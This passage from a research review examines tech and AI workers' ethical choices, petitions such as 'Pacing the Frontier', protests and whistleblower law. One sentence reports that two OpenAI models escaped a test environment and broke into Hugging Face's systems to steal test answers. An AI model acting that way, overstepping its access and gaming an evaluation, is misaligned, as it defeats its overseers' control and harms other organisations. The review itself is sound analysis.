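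The 45% figure may be a better guide to work in a company, where more privacy usually means less revenue. When one option offered more revenue and the other more privacy, the gain over the neutral wording was only 14 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. One participant who had chosen privacy said a higher payout would have changed their decision. Participants may also have guessed from the wording "lower user privacy" which answer the researchers wanted, and their choices did not affect real users or income.

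Akgul and Mazurek (2026), in *Nudging Developers Toward Privacy*, showed 42 developers reports of privacy complaints from users of their own apps to see whether the reports would prompt them to plan improvements. This was closer to real work because the developers had actual apps to change, though planning a change is still easier than making one.

### What engineers build

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem of hypothetical answers by examining finished software. About 400 machine learning engineers each built a system to predict people's maths scores from details in a job application. Most were on a university bootcamp, where this was graded homework, and some were freelancers. The researchers ran each system on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. They also altered only an applicant's sex to see whether the prediction changed.

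Researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups. The first received data with realistic gaps in who was included, and the second received data without those gaps. The third received the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the data with gaps, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce systematic errors. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. Most didn't follow its advice, however, and their systems performed worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code.

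This suggests that a company could do more about bias by paying for better data than by reminding its engineers to care. Better data also made people work harder, which accounted for a third of the improvement. But at work, a reminder might lead an engineer to ask for better data, and the experiment could not detect that benefit because it fixed what data each engineer had.

### Choosing defence work

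CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested how the purpose of a project affects people's willingness to work on it. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports on a survey emailed to about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020, which received 160 responses. In general, 38% of respondents felt positive about AI projects funded by the US defence department, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

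Each respondent read about one of five contracts that their employer was considering. Two would use machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, one in the United States and one with allies. Two would give soldiers augmented reality headsets to make them more effective in battle, one for the United States alone and one with allies. The fifth was for office administration.

Of the 21 people who read about disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with only 42% of the 19 who read about the American battlefield project. These groups are small, so with the margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 70 percentage points. Combining the American and allied versions gives firmer evidence. Average willingness was 0.9 points higher for the humanitarian projects than for the battlefield ones, and 0.6 points higher than for office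 work. Working with allies made no significant difference.

The contracts differed in technology as well as purpose, since one involved weather forecasting and the other headsets. Some respondents may have found forecasting more interesting, and interesting research problems were among the main attractions of defence work in the same survey. A better test would use the same technology in both contracts and vary only its purpose. For example, a drone camera could be used to find either flood survivors or enemy soldiers.

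People who disliked a contract mostly considered quiet responses. In the battlefield groups, the most common response was to avoid working on the project. Few respondents in any group considered resigning or protesting publicly. Many may not know that a project is for the military, since only 17% of those asked said they always knew who funded their projects.

CSET later compared these results with a larger survey by RAND, an American research organisation. Of RAND's 1,178 respondents, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, though most accepted many other military uses. CSET says RAND's question about comfort measures attitudes, while its own question about willingness measures behaviour, but people who say they would join a project are only predicting what they would do. Both surveys had response rates of a few percent or less, so neither reliably shows how many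 AI workers would accept a given contract.

### How much pay people would give up

No experiment seems to have measured how much pay tech workers would give up to avoid harmful work. The closest evidence from the industry is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, which surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates about real job searches. Respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six listed considerations, and 65% had applied to at least one of five large technology companies.

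The researchers also looked for people who had applied to a company with a record of something that concerned them, such as privacy violations or military use. After seeing examples of what the company had done, only 55% said they were less likely to apply. They all saw examples, so there is no comparison group for measuring the effect of the information. Many students said they couldn't be choosy, including one who would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others admitted that the salary and having the company's name on their CV mattered more to them.

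Students also underestimated how much others cared. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, only 1% thought this was the usual view in their field. People who think few others share their concern may keep quiet, and an experiment could test whether telling them the real figure makes them speak up.

Research on other workers suggests that ethics does affect pay. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) found in both administrative data and experiments that work people consider immoral pays more, and that those more willing to act immorally tended to end up in such work. If the same is true of technology, surveys of staff at a controversial company will miss many of the people who object most, because they never applied.

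Vanessa Burbano of Columbia Business School ran field experiments in two online labour marketplaces, where people bid for real jobs. In one marketplace, workers asked for 44% less pay after learning about the employer's social responsibility. That is a large effect, but accepting less pay from an employer that does good is different from turning down a well-paid career because a product does harm.

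Researchers can measure such trade-offs among tech workers. TechTarget, a technology news site, reported on a working paper that found tech workers would give up about 25% of their pay for remote or hybrid work. Earlier studies, which asked hypothetical questions, had put the figure at 5% to 10%. So people can misjudge how much pay they would give up even when they have no reason to flatter themselves. They do have a reason when the question is about ethics, and may well overstate the amount.

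### From imagined cases to work

Imagined cases leave out most of what makes objecting difficult. Participants are told what the problem is, they have time to think, and nobody's promotion depends on the answer. Imagined cases also leave out some of the ways an engineer might solve the problem. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer would rarely have just two options.

An experiment can still be useful if people exaggerate how well they would behave, because if both groups exaggerate equally, the difference between them will be about right. This makes CSET's gap between battlefield and humanitarian work more believable than the exact share willing to do either. But the difference could disappear at work if a deadline or a manager matters much more than what the researchers varied. Tahaei and colleagues' privacy wording had a smaller effect when revenue was mentioned, which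 suggests this could happen.

The card game Widder and colleagues ran with company teams and activists shows how much a hypothetical setting can change what people say. Players randomly paired each technology with a complication, such as a blind user or locusts, which led them to consider more than the products they usually reviewed. A card reading "random crashes" led one man to tell his teammates that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, although they often discussed safety.

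Players said it was easier to be critical when they weren't discussing anyone's project. One who had seen similar exercises in ethics training said people became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own work. Widder and colleagues therefore doubt that such games change products directly, but they think the games may help coworkers discover who shares their concerns, which could make it easier to raise those concerns together later.

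Every team played the game, and participants compared it with ordinary meetings from memory, so this was not a controlled experiment. The study also changed several things at once. Most company players had no manager present, their employer was not recording them, and their pay did not depend on what they said. To find out which of these mattered, researchers could ask some teams to discuss their own product without the manager and others to play the game with the manager present.

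Companies seldom allow that kind of trial. Many teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to let them in because the work was sensitive. Technology companies know how to run randomised trials, since they routinely run them on their users, but they may worry more about the results. A record showing that staff spotted a harm before launch could leak or end up in court. Managers may also dislike deliberately giving some teams a weaker review. Engineers also talk to one another, so a warning given to one team can soon reach the next.

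A company introducing an ethics review could avoid some of these problems by drawing lots to decide which teams get it first, since it will rarely have enough reviewers to start with every team at once. Every team would get the review eventually, and in the meantime the company could compare how many designs changed before launch in teams with and without it.

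## Petitions and organised protest by AI workers

Tech workers who sign a petition against their employer's plans can lose a promotion or a job, so signing is usually better evidence of concern than answering a survey, which takes a few minutes. A signature is weaker evidence when the employer supports the petition, as two frontier AI companies did in July 2026.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

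On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures and, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 by September. A week before the statement came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

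The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need more time to deal with the risks, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

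Some news reports overstated what the workers had asked for. ABC13's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The workers had asked only for the means to slow it later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that they were not asking any company to slow down at the moment, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that their statement is "not a call to stop".

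The mistake is understandable because some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed despite opposing a stop, and their colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Signing shows that someone agreed with the request, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with the tools.

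The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the organisers chose the wording so that people with differing views could all sign the letter. He notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wrote "pace" rather than "pause" and left out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, replied that the wording was still too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could make possible.

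The statement also doesn't describe the tools. Nolan reports that companies want a neutral, government-backed way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to apply the same rules to every company at once. Without that, a company that slowed down could not be sure its rivals had done the same. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signatory, would start by requiring companies to disclose more about the models they are training and using internally.

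### Who signed, and what it cost them

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. These people have far more influence over what their companies build than the engineers in the interview studies did.

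A GitHub user copied the list on the first day. The copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) gave only their employer's name.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN. So most of the signatories were publicly agreeing with their own management. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, by contrast, current and former staff asked AI companies to let them criticise those companies.

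Meta's staff probably took more of a risk by signing than Anthropic's did. On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was promoting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). That doesn't strictly contradict the statement, but an engineer at Meta could not assume he would approve of signing it. Each of the 62 signatures from Meta may therefore be stronger evidence of concern than each of the 533 from Anthropic.

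The companies gave up very little by endorsing the request. Four days before the statement appeared, OpenAI was among the companies that Nvidia's chief executive rallied behind a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such models would make pacing harder, because a government can't easily control a model that people all over the world already have. In October, after reading Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not pace its development on its own. This is consistent with the statement's argument that companies would lose too much by slowing down alone, but it also means that the endorsement didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down.

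One reader of Mowshowitz's first post doubted that the statement would achieve much, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as one did at OpenAI in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made no threat, and the government they addressed doesn't depend on them for its work in the same way. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed and said that public statements by credible people give officials political cover to act.

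### What share of a company signed

Readers who see 533 signatures naturally want to know what share of Anthropic that is. The answer depends on whom they count as staff.

| Anthropic staff counted | Number | 533 signatories as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, May 2026 | About 3,000 | 18% |
| All staff, June 2026 | 4,747 | 11% |
| All staff on LinkedIn, July 2026 | 5,567 | 10% |
| Engineering staff only, June 2026 | 1,383 | 39% |

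The first figure comes from an organisation chart in Palazzolo's *Anthropic* (2026). The two June figures are estimates from Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the LinkedIn count. Anthropic was growing so fast that a figure a few months old could be badly out of date, and Epoch AI, a research group, warns that even a newly reported headcount for an AI company may be months old.

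The 39% figure is particularly doubtful because it divides all signatories, technical or not, by the number of engineers alone. The Anthropic signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and several people in sales. Many others gave no job title, so the list doesn't show how many were technical. If three-quarters of the 533 signatories were, the share would be 29%. Revelio Labs also puts more Anthropic employees in finance and operations than in engineering, which is surprising for a company that trains AI models. If it has put some researchers in the wrong category, the true share of technical staff who signed is even lower.

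The shares for other companies are no more reliable. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided 350 OpenAI signatories by 10,473 people on LinkedIn and got 3.3%. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, had put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March, which would make the share 7.8%. For Google, Trask divided 199 signatories by the 10,219 people he counted at "Google / DeepMind". Google as a whole employs many times that number, and at least one signatory worked on security for Google Cloud's media customers.

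Even a perfect headcount would not show how many employees agreed with the statement. Assuming that everyone who signed agreed with it:

share who signed = share who saw it × share of those who agreed × share of those who then signed

As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of Anthropic's staff saw the statement. If 70% of them agreed with it and 20% of those who agreed signed, then 11% of staff signed (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2). If only 20% agreed but 70% of those signed, the share is also 11%. The same list of signatures could therefore come from a company where most people agreed or one where few did.

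Some people may have agreed with the statement but not signed it because they feared for their careers, did not want strangers to contact them, or were busy that week. That 267 people signed anonymously suggests that the first two concerns were fairly common. Others may not have signed because they thought the statement far too weak, or because they thought governments should leave AI alone.

Leaders can also raise the number of signatures. When a chief executive signs and the company says it supports a petition, some employees will sign because it seems expected of them, so a signature doesn't always show agreement. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff would measure opinion much better. It could also cover whether AI development should slow down now, which the statement leaves out.

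### Project Maven and the problem of replacement

The best-known protest by AI workers was against Google, which in 2018 was supplying AI to Project Maven, a US defence department programme to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, asking him to cancel the work and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. More than 3,000 had signed the letter by April, and about a dozen resigned.

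In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI weapons, although it said it would continue other work with the military. The signatories had therefore stopped one contract without winning the wider promise they wanted. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

Google then had about 85,000 employees, counting the rest of its parent company, so 3,000 signatures came to less than 4% of staff. A much larger share of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Google signatories, however, were opposing their employer, and they wanted something it could do by itself. Their demand would also cost Google little, since managers had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million and the company's annual revenue was more than $100 billion.

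The programme continued without Google, because Palantir, an American data company, took over much of the work. The protest changed what Google built but did not stop the US military from using AI to analyse drone footage. Employees at one company can't stop this kind of work, even if many of them sign a petition, when another company is willing to take the contract.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same demands. The signatories believed that the government was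 trying to make each company give in for fear that another would do so first.

Their employers had a strong reason not to listen, because a large customer had just become available. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* reported that both companies were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI signed its own military deal on the day of the letter, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. OpenAI said its agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that the wording was strict enough. The letter did not keep the companies to a common position, though it may have made accepting terms without any limits harder for OpenAI.

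*Pacing the Frontier* extends the same reasoning to the whole industry. If work that one company refuses goes to another, only a rule that binds every company will stop it. This helps explain why AI workers who once petitioned their employer to refuse work from the government were asking the government for help eight years later.

### Protests over jobs, immigration and Israel

In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter criticising how fast the company was developing AI. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that had campaigned on carbon emissions, organised the letter. The signatories wanted clean energy for data centres, a say for ordinary employees in how the company used AI, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

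Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts a month earlier, so some people may have signed mainly because they feared for their jobs. The letter's range of demands probably attracted more signatures but makes them harder to interpret, because someone who cared only about carbon emissions counts the same as someone who objected to surveillance. Amazon had roughly 350,000 corporate employees, so it could also point out that more than 99% of them had not signed. The company defended its record on clean energy and did not agree to the demands.

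Immigration enforcement led to further protests in early 2026, when hundreds of Google employees called on the company to disclose and end its work for American immigration agencies. Here too, employees may not know what their company supplies, because the engineers who maintain a general-purpose cloud service may be unable to tell whether it is storing payroll records or helping an agency find people to deport.

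Microsoft employees protested against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud services with petitions, interruptions of company events and, in August 2025, a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of those involved. In September it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

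Smith credited the newspaper's reporting for the decision. The protesters had asked for much more, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel. The effects of the reporting and the protests are hard to separate, because protests give journalists a reason to investigate and often put them in touch with sources. The protesters probably helped keep attention on the issue, but without the evidence about the recordings, Microsoft might well have changed nothing.

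Some employees have turned to unions, hoping for more lasting influence. In 2025, about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and sold cloud services to Israel. A union can pay for lawyers and keep going after a petition is over. But when British law compels an employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to negotiate about pay, hours and holidays. Staff who want a say over military customers would still have to persuade Google to discuss the subject, or be prepared to strike.

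### How common protests are and when they work

Collective Actions in Tech, a public database that the researchers Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan helped to build, lists hundreds of petitions, strikes, walkouts and other joint actions. These include protests by warehouse workers and drivers as well as engineers, and many are about pay and working conditions. The industry has millions of workers, so public protest about the effects of a product appears to be rare. But the database relies on public reports, so it will miss internal petitions that nobody leaked, including any that management quietly accepted.

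That makes it risky to calculate a success rate from known protests. Companies may settle the easiest disputes before anyone hears of them, which would make protest look less effective than it is. Journalists may also prefer to write about victories, which would have the opposite effect.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) divides the process of dealing with harms into three steps: someone identifies a harm, someone with authority decides what to do about it, and the organisation responds. Workers can be very good at identifying harms but have no part in deciding what to do about them. They then claim a right to take part because they are subject to the system themselves, want control over what they make, or know things about it that other people don't.

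These grounds help explain why the petitions differ. Amazon's employees could say that AI threatened their own jobs. The Maven signatories objected to the use of their work in war, and managers could easily reply that the work belongs to the company. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* relied mainly on their knowledge of how quickly AI is taking over research inside the companies, which few outsiders can see. That knowledge gives a government good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

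In these cases, the cost to the employer seems to matter more than the number of signatures. Google gave up a small contract, and Microsoft gave up part of a customer's business. Despite years of protest, Google kept Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion with the Israeli government, which it shares with Amazon. A few famous disputes can't establish a rule, but Widder and colleagues' interviews with individual engineers showed much the same pattern.

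### Colleagues who disagree and employers who refuse

Protesters rarely speak for all AI workers. In CSET's survey, more AI professionals felt positive than negative about defence-funded projects. Some supporters believe democracies need to keep ahead of their rivals. Supporters seldom organise petitions because they already have what they want, so the public hears mostly from those who object.

*Pacing the Frontier* has opponents too. Axios reports fears that slowing down in the United States would let China take the lead and hurt a stock market that now depends heavily on AI. Mowshowitz mentions critics who see any international agreement on AI as a step towards tyranny, and others who suspect that companies support pacing for profit. The suspicion about profit is reasonable to raise, since a limit on new models could protect the leading companies. It fits the signatories less well, because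 many of them hold shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

Employers have argued that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in 2018 that the company would continue to sell technology to the US military and would try to find other work for employees who objected. Reassignment is a fair answer to employees who don't want to take part themselves, but not to those who think the company shouldn't do military work.

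Employers also distinguish between an employee's opinion and how the employee expresses it. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus at its offices in New York and California. It said they had disrupted other people's work, and its chief executive told staff that the office was not a place to fight over politics. A company can reasonably stop people from occupying an executive's office. The organisers said Google had also dismissed bystanders, which Google denied.

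Dismissals make later protests harder to interpret. An employee who still signs a petition after seeing 50 colleagues lose their jobs probably cares a good deal about the issue. But if fewer people sign the next one, managers can't tell whether their staff now accept the contract or have only grown more careful.

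## Resignations, whistleblowing and the terms of employment

Companies can usually keep employees quiet without dismissing them. Staff at frontier AI companies may have signed contracts that limit what they can say, own shares they could lose, or need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. These constraints are a stronger deterrent to someone who speaks alone than to someone who signs a petition alongside the chief executive, and some still apply after the person leaves the company.

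### What a contract can forbid

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal what they know about the company, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise it, even in general terms. An engineer bound by both risks a lawsuit for saying that a model failed a safety test or that the company is careless.

Companies need some confidentiality because a rival could copy a system from a detailed enough description, but confidentiality agreements often cover much more. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, distinguishes trade secrets from the wider category of confidential information, which includes anything non-public, even internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An engineer who reveals that the company skipped a test may break the contract even if the information is useless to competitors.

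The best evidence that these clauses silence people comes from a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the report's finding that broad agreements deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, treats imposing such an agreement as an offence in itself, and in one case won a penalty of $18 million. But its rule protects people who report breaches of securities law to the commission, which is little help to someone worried about a dangerous AI model.

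### Shares and the threat of losing them

An engineer with $1 million in shares due to vest next year forfeits them by resigning in protest. Engineers who are fired usually lose their unvested shares too, so the shares discourage people from objecting as well as from leaving.

Vested shares ought to be safer because employees have already earned them, but employees of a private company can't sell them freely. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff often depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges and controls the sale of employees' shares to investors. Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken that control, at least once staff are free to sell. But it won't protect unvested shares, and OpenAI is still private.

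A company's threat to take back shares can deter employees from criticizing it, even if the company never carries out the threat. For example, an engineer who holds $2 million in vested shares and sees a 5% chance of losing them over one critical post faces an expected loss of $100,000.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in the spring of 2024, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

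In mid-May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

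Altman's first point may well be true, but the provision could still have done harm, because a company never has to enforce a clause that everyone obeys. Nobody can now count the people it silenced, since those who signed could not say so, and some of them may have had no criticism to make. The case does show that press coverage made the company back down. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered Kokotajlo very little.

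### The four requests

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little duty to share it, so staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

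1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

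The first request would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreement. The fourth is the most demanding, because the company would have to promise not to punish people for breaking a contract. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process where an adequate one exists, but they did not say who decides whether that process has failed. An employee who loses an argument about a launch will often think it has failed. A company could fairly reply that people will write fewer frank internal memos if any colleague may publish them.

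Of the eight former employees who signed, six did so openly. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name; the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Nearly a quarter of the people on the first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier*, which two of the main employers supported, withheld their names. Thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if staff hide their names mainly from their own management.

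### Visas, layoffs and blacklisting

An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has a grace period of up to 60 days, so a dispute at work can end with a family moving abroad. One engineer in the interviews described earlier said that visa holders in this position take whatever work they can get. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls visa status a powerful deterrent to reporting. Both are reasonable grounds for thinking that fear of losing a visa keeps people from speaking up, but neither shows how many people it affects. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare visa holders with colleagues who do the same work but could stay in the country if they lost their jobs.

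Layoffs make losing a job worse because the next one is harder to find. More than 200,000 tech workers lost their jobs in 2026, according to a tracker cited in KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers 'Anxious and Overworked,' New Report Says* (2026). The article covers a survey of 373 tech workers by TechEquity, a research and advocacy organisation in Oakland, and What We Will, a workers' group. Of those surveyed, 78% said that AI had increased stress at work. Among those with jobs, 64% said that AI had significantly changed their workplace, and 76% were concerned about how it would affect their job security.

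These percentages probably overstate how anxious tech workers are in general. The survey was an online form, and What We Will told people that their answers could support "pro-labor legislative campaigns". The group was founded in response to mass layoffs, so people who had lost a job or feared losing one were more likely to hear of the survey and fill it in. The figures also measure how worried workers are, not whether they keep quiet. A worried engineer may keep quiet about a harmful feature, or may decide they will lose the job anyway and speak up.

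Informal blacklisting would especially harm AI researchers, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. It is also the hardest of these pressures to prove, since rejected applicants rarely learn the reason. The evidence is mostly warnings, as when a director told an engineer in the humanitarian sector that his career there was more or less over. Some well-known critics have found good jobs, but outside the AI companies. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group, and Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, became president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It is hard to infer from their careers how an unknown junior engineer would fare.

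### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws in the United States mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. This leaves out many of the risks that worry AI researchers, because no law yet forbids them. Legislators have tried to close the gap.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of the law | No |
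| California's SB 53 | All employees | Breaches of SB 53 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes, above a high threshold |
| EU whistleblower law, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Mostly no |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and contractors in the version attached to a defence bill | Breaches of the law and substantial, specific dangers | Yes |

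SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, the law helps whistleblowers mainly by making the published plans binding, so that an employee who reports that a company is ignoring its plan is reporting a breach of the law.

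Protection for reporting dangers that break no law is much narrower. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An engineer would find it hard to predict whether a new kind of failure would injure more than 50 people.

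It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for such risks. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, although companies often rely on them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

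California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large. Employees can also sue for damages, and the state makes these cases easier to win by shifting the burden of proof towards the employer.

SB 53 does address one cause of silence, ignorance of the law, by requiring employers to post notices of workers' rights. Luskin (2025) welcomes this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's attorney general must publish anonymised information every year from 2027 about the reports that covered employees make. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

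The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the Act since August 2026. It covers more kinds of worker than California's law does and also protects relatives who might face retaliation, which could matter to couples who both work in AI. It mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but European law probably won't stop a Californian employer from firing them.

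The proposed US law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go furthest. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and LawAI says the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped create support for it. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

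The bill would not remove every pressure described above. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who has made a protected disclosure, but would not penalise a company for imposing one, so an employee still deciding whether to speak may be as frightened as before. Sayidali and colleagues think the wording leaves unclear whether taking back shares would count as retaliation, and unpaid outside testers would get no protection. AIWI, which Koch founded, adds that the bill bars blacklisting but doesn't mention visas. These critics campaign for stronger laws, but a court would have to settle the points they raise.

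### What companies have promised

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let people disclose that such a clause exists. This is close to the first request in the Right to Warn letter.

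A company can change such a policy at any time, so SB 53's requirements are firmer where they apply. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its response, and inform its board every quarter. LawAI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that was publicly known to qualify as a large developer in January 2026, because the definition depends partly on how much computing power a company has used for training.

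None of this meets the third and fourth requests. SB 53 protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not disclosures of confidential information to journalists.

### Two disputed dismissals

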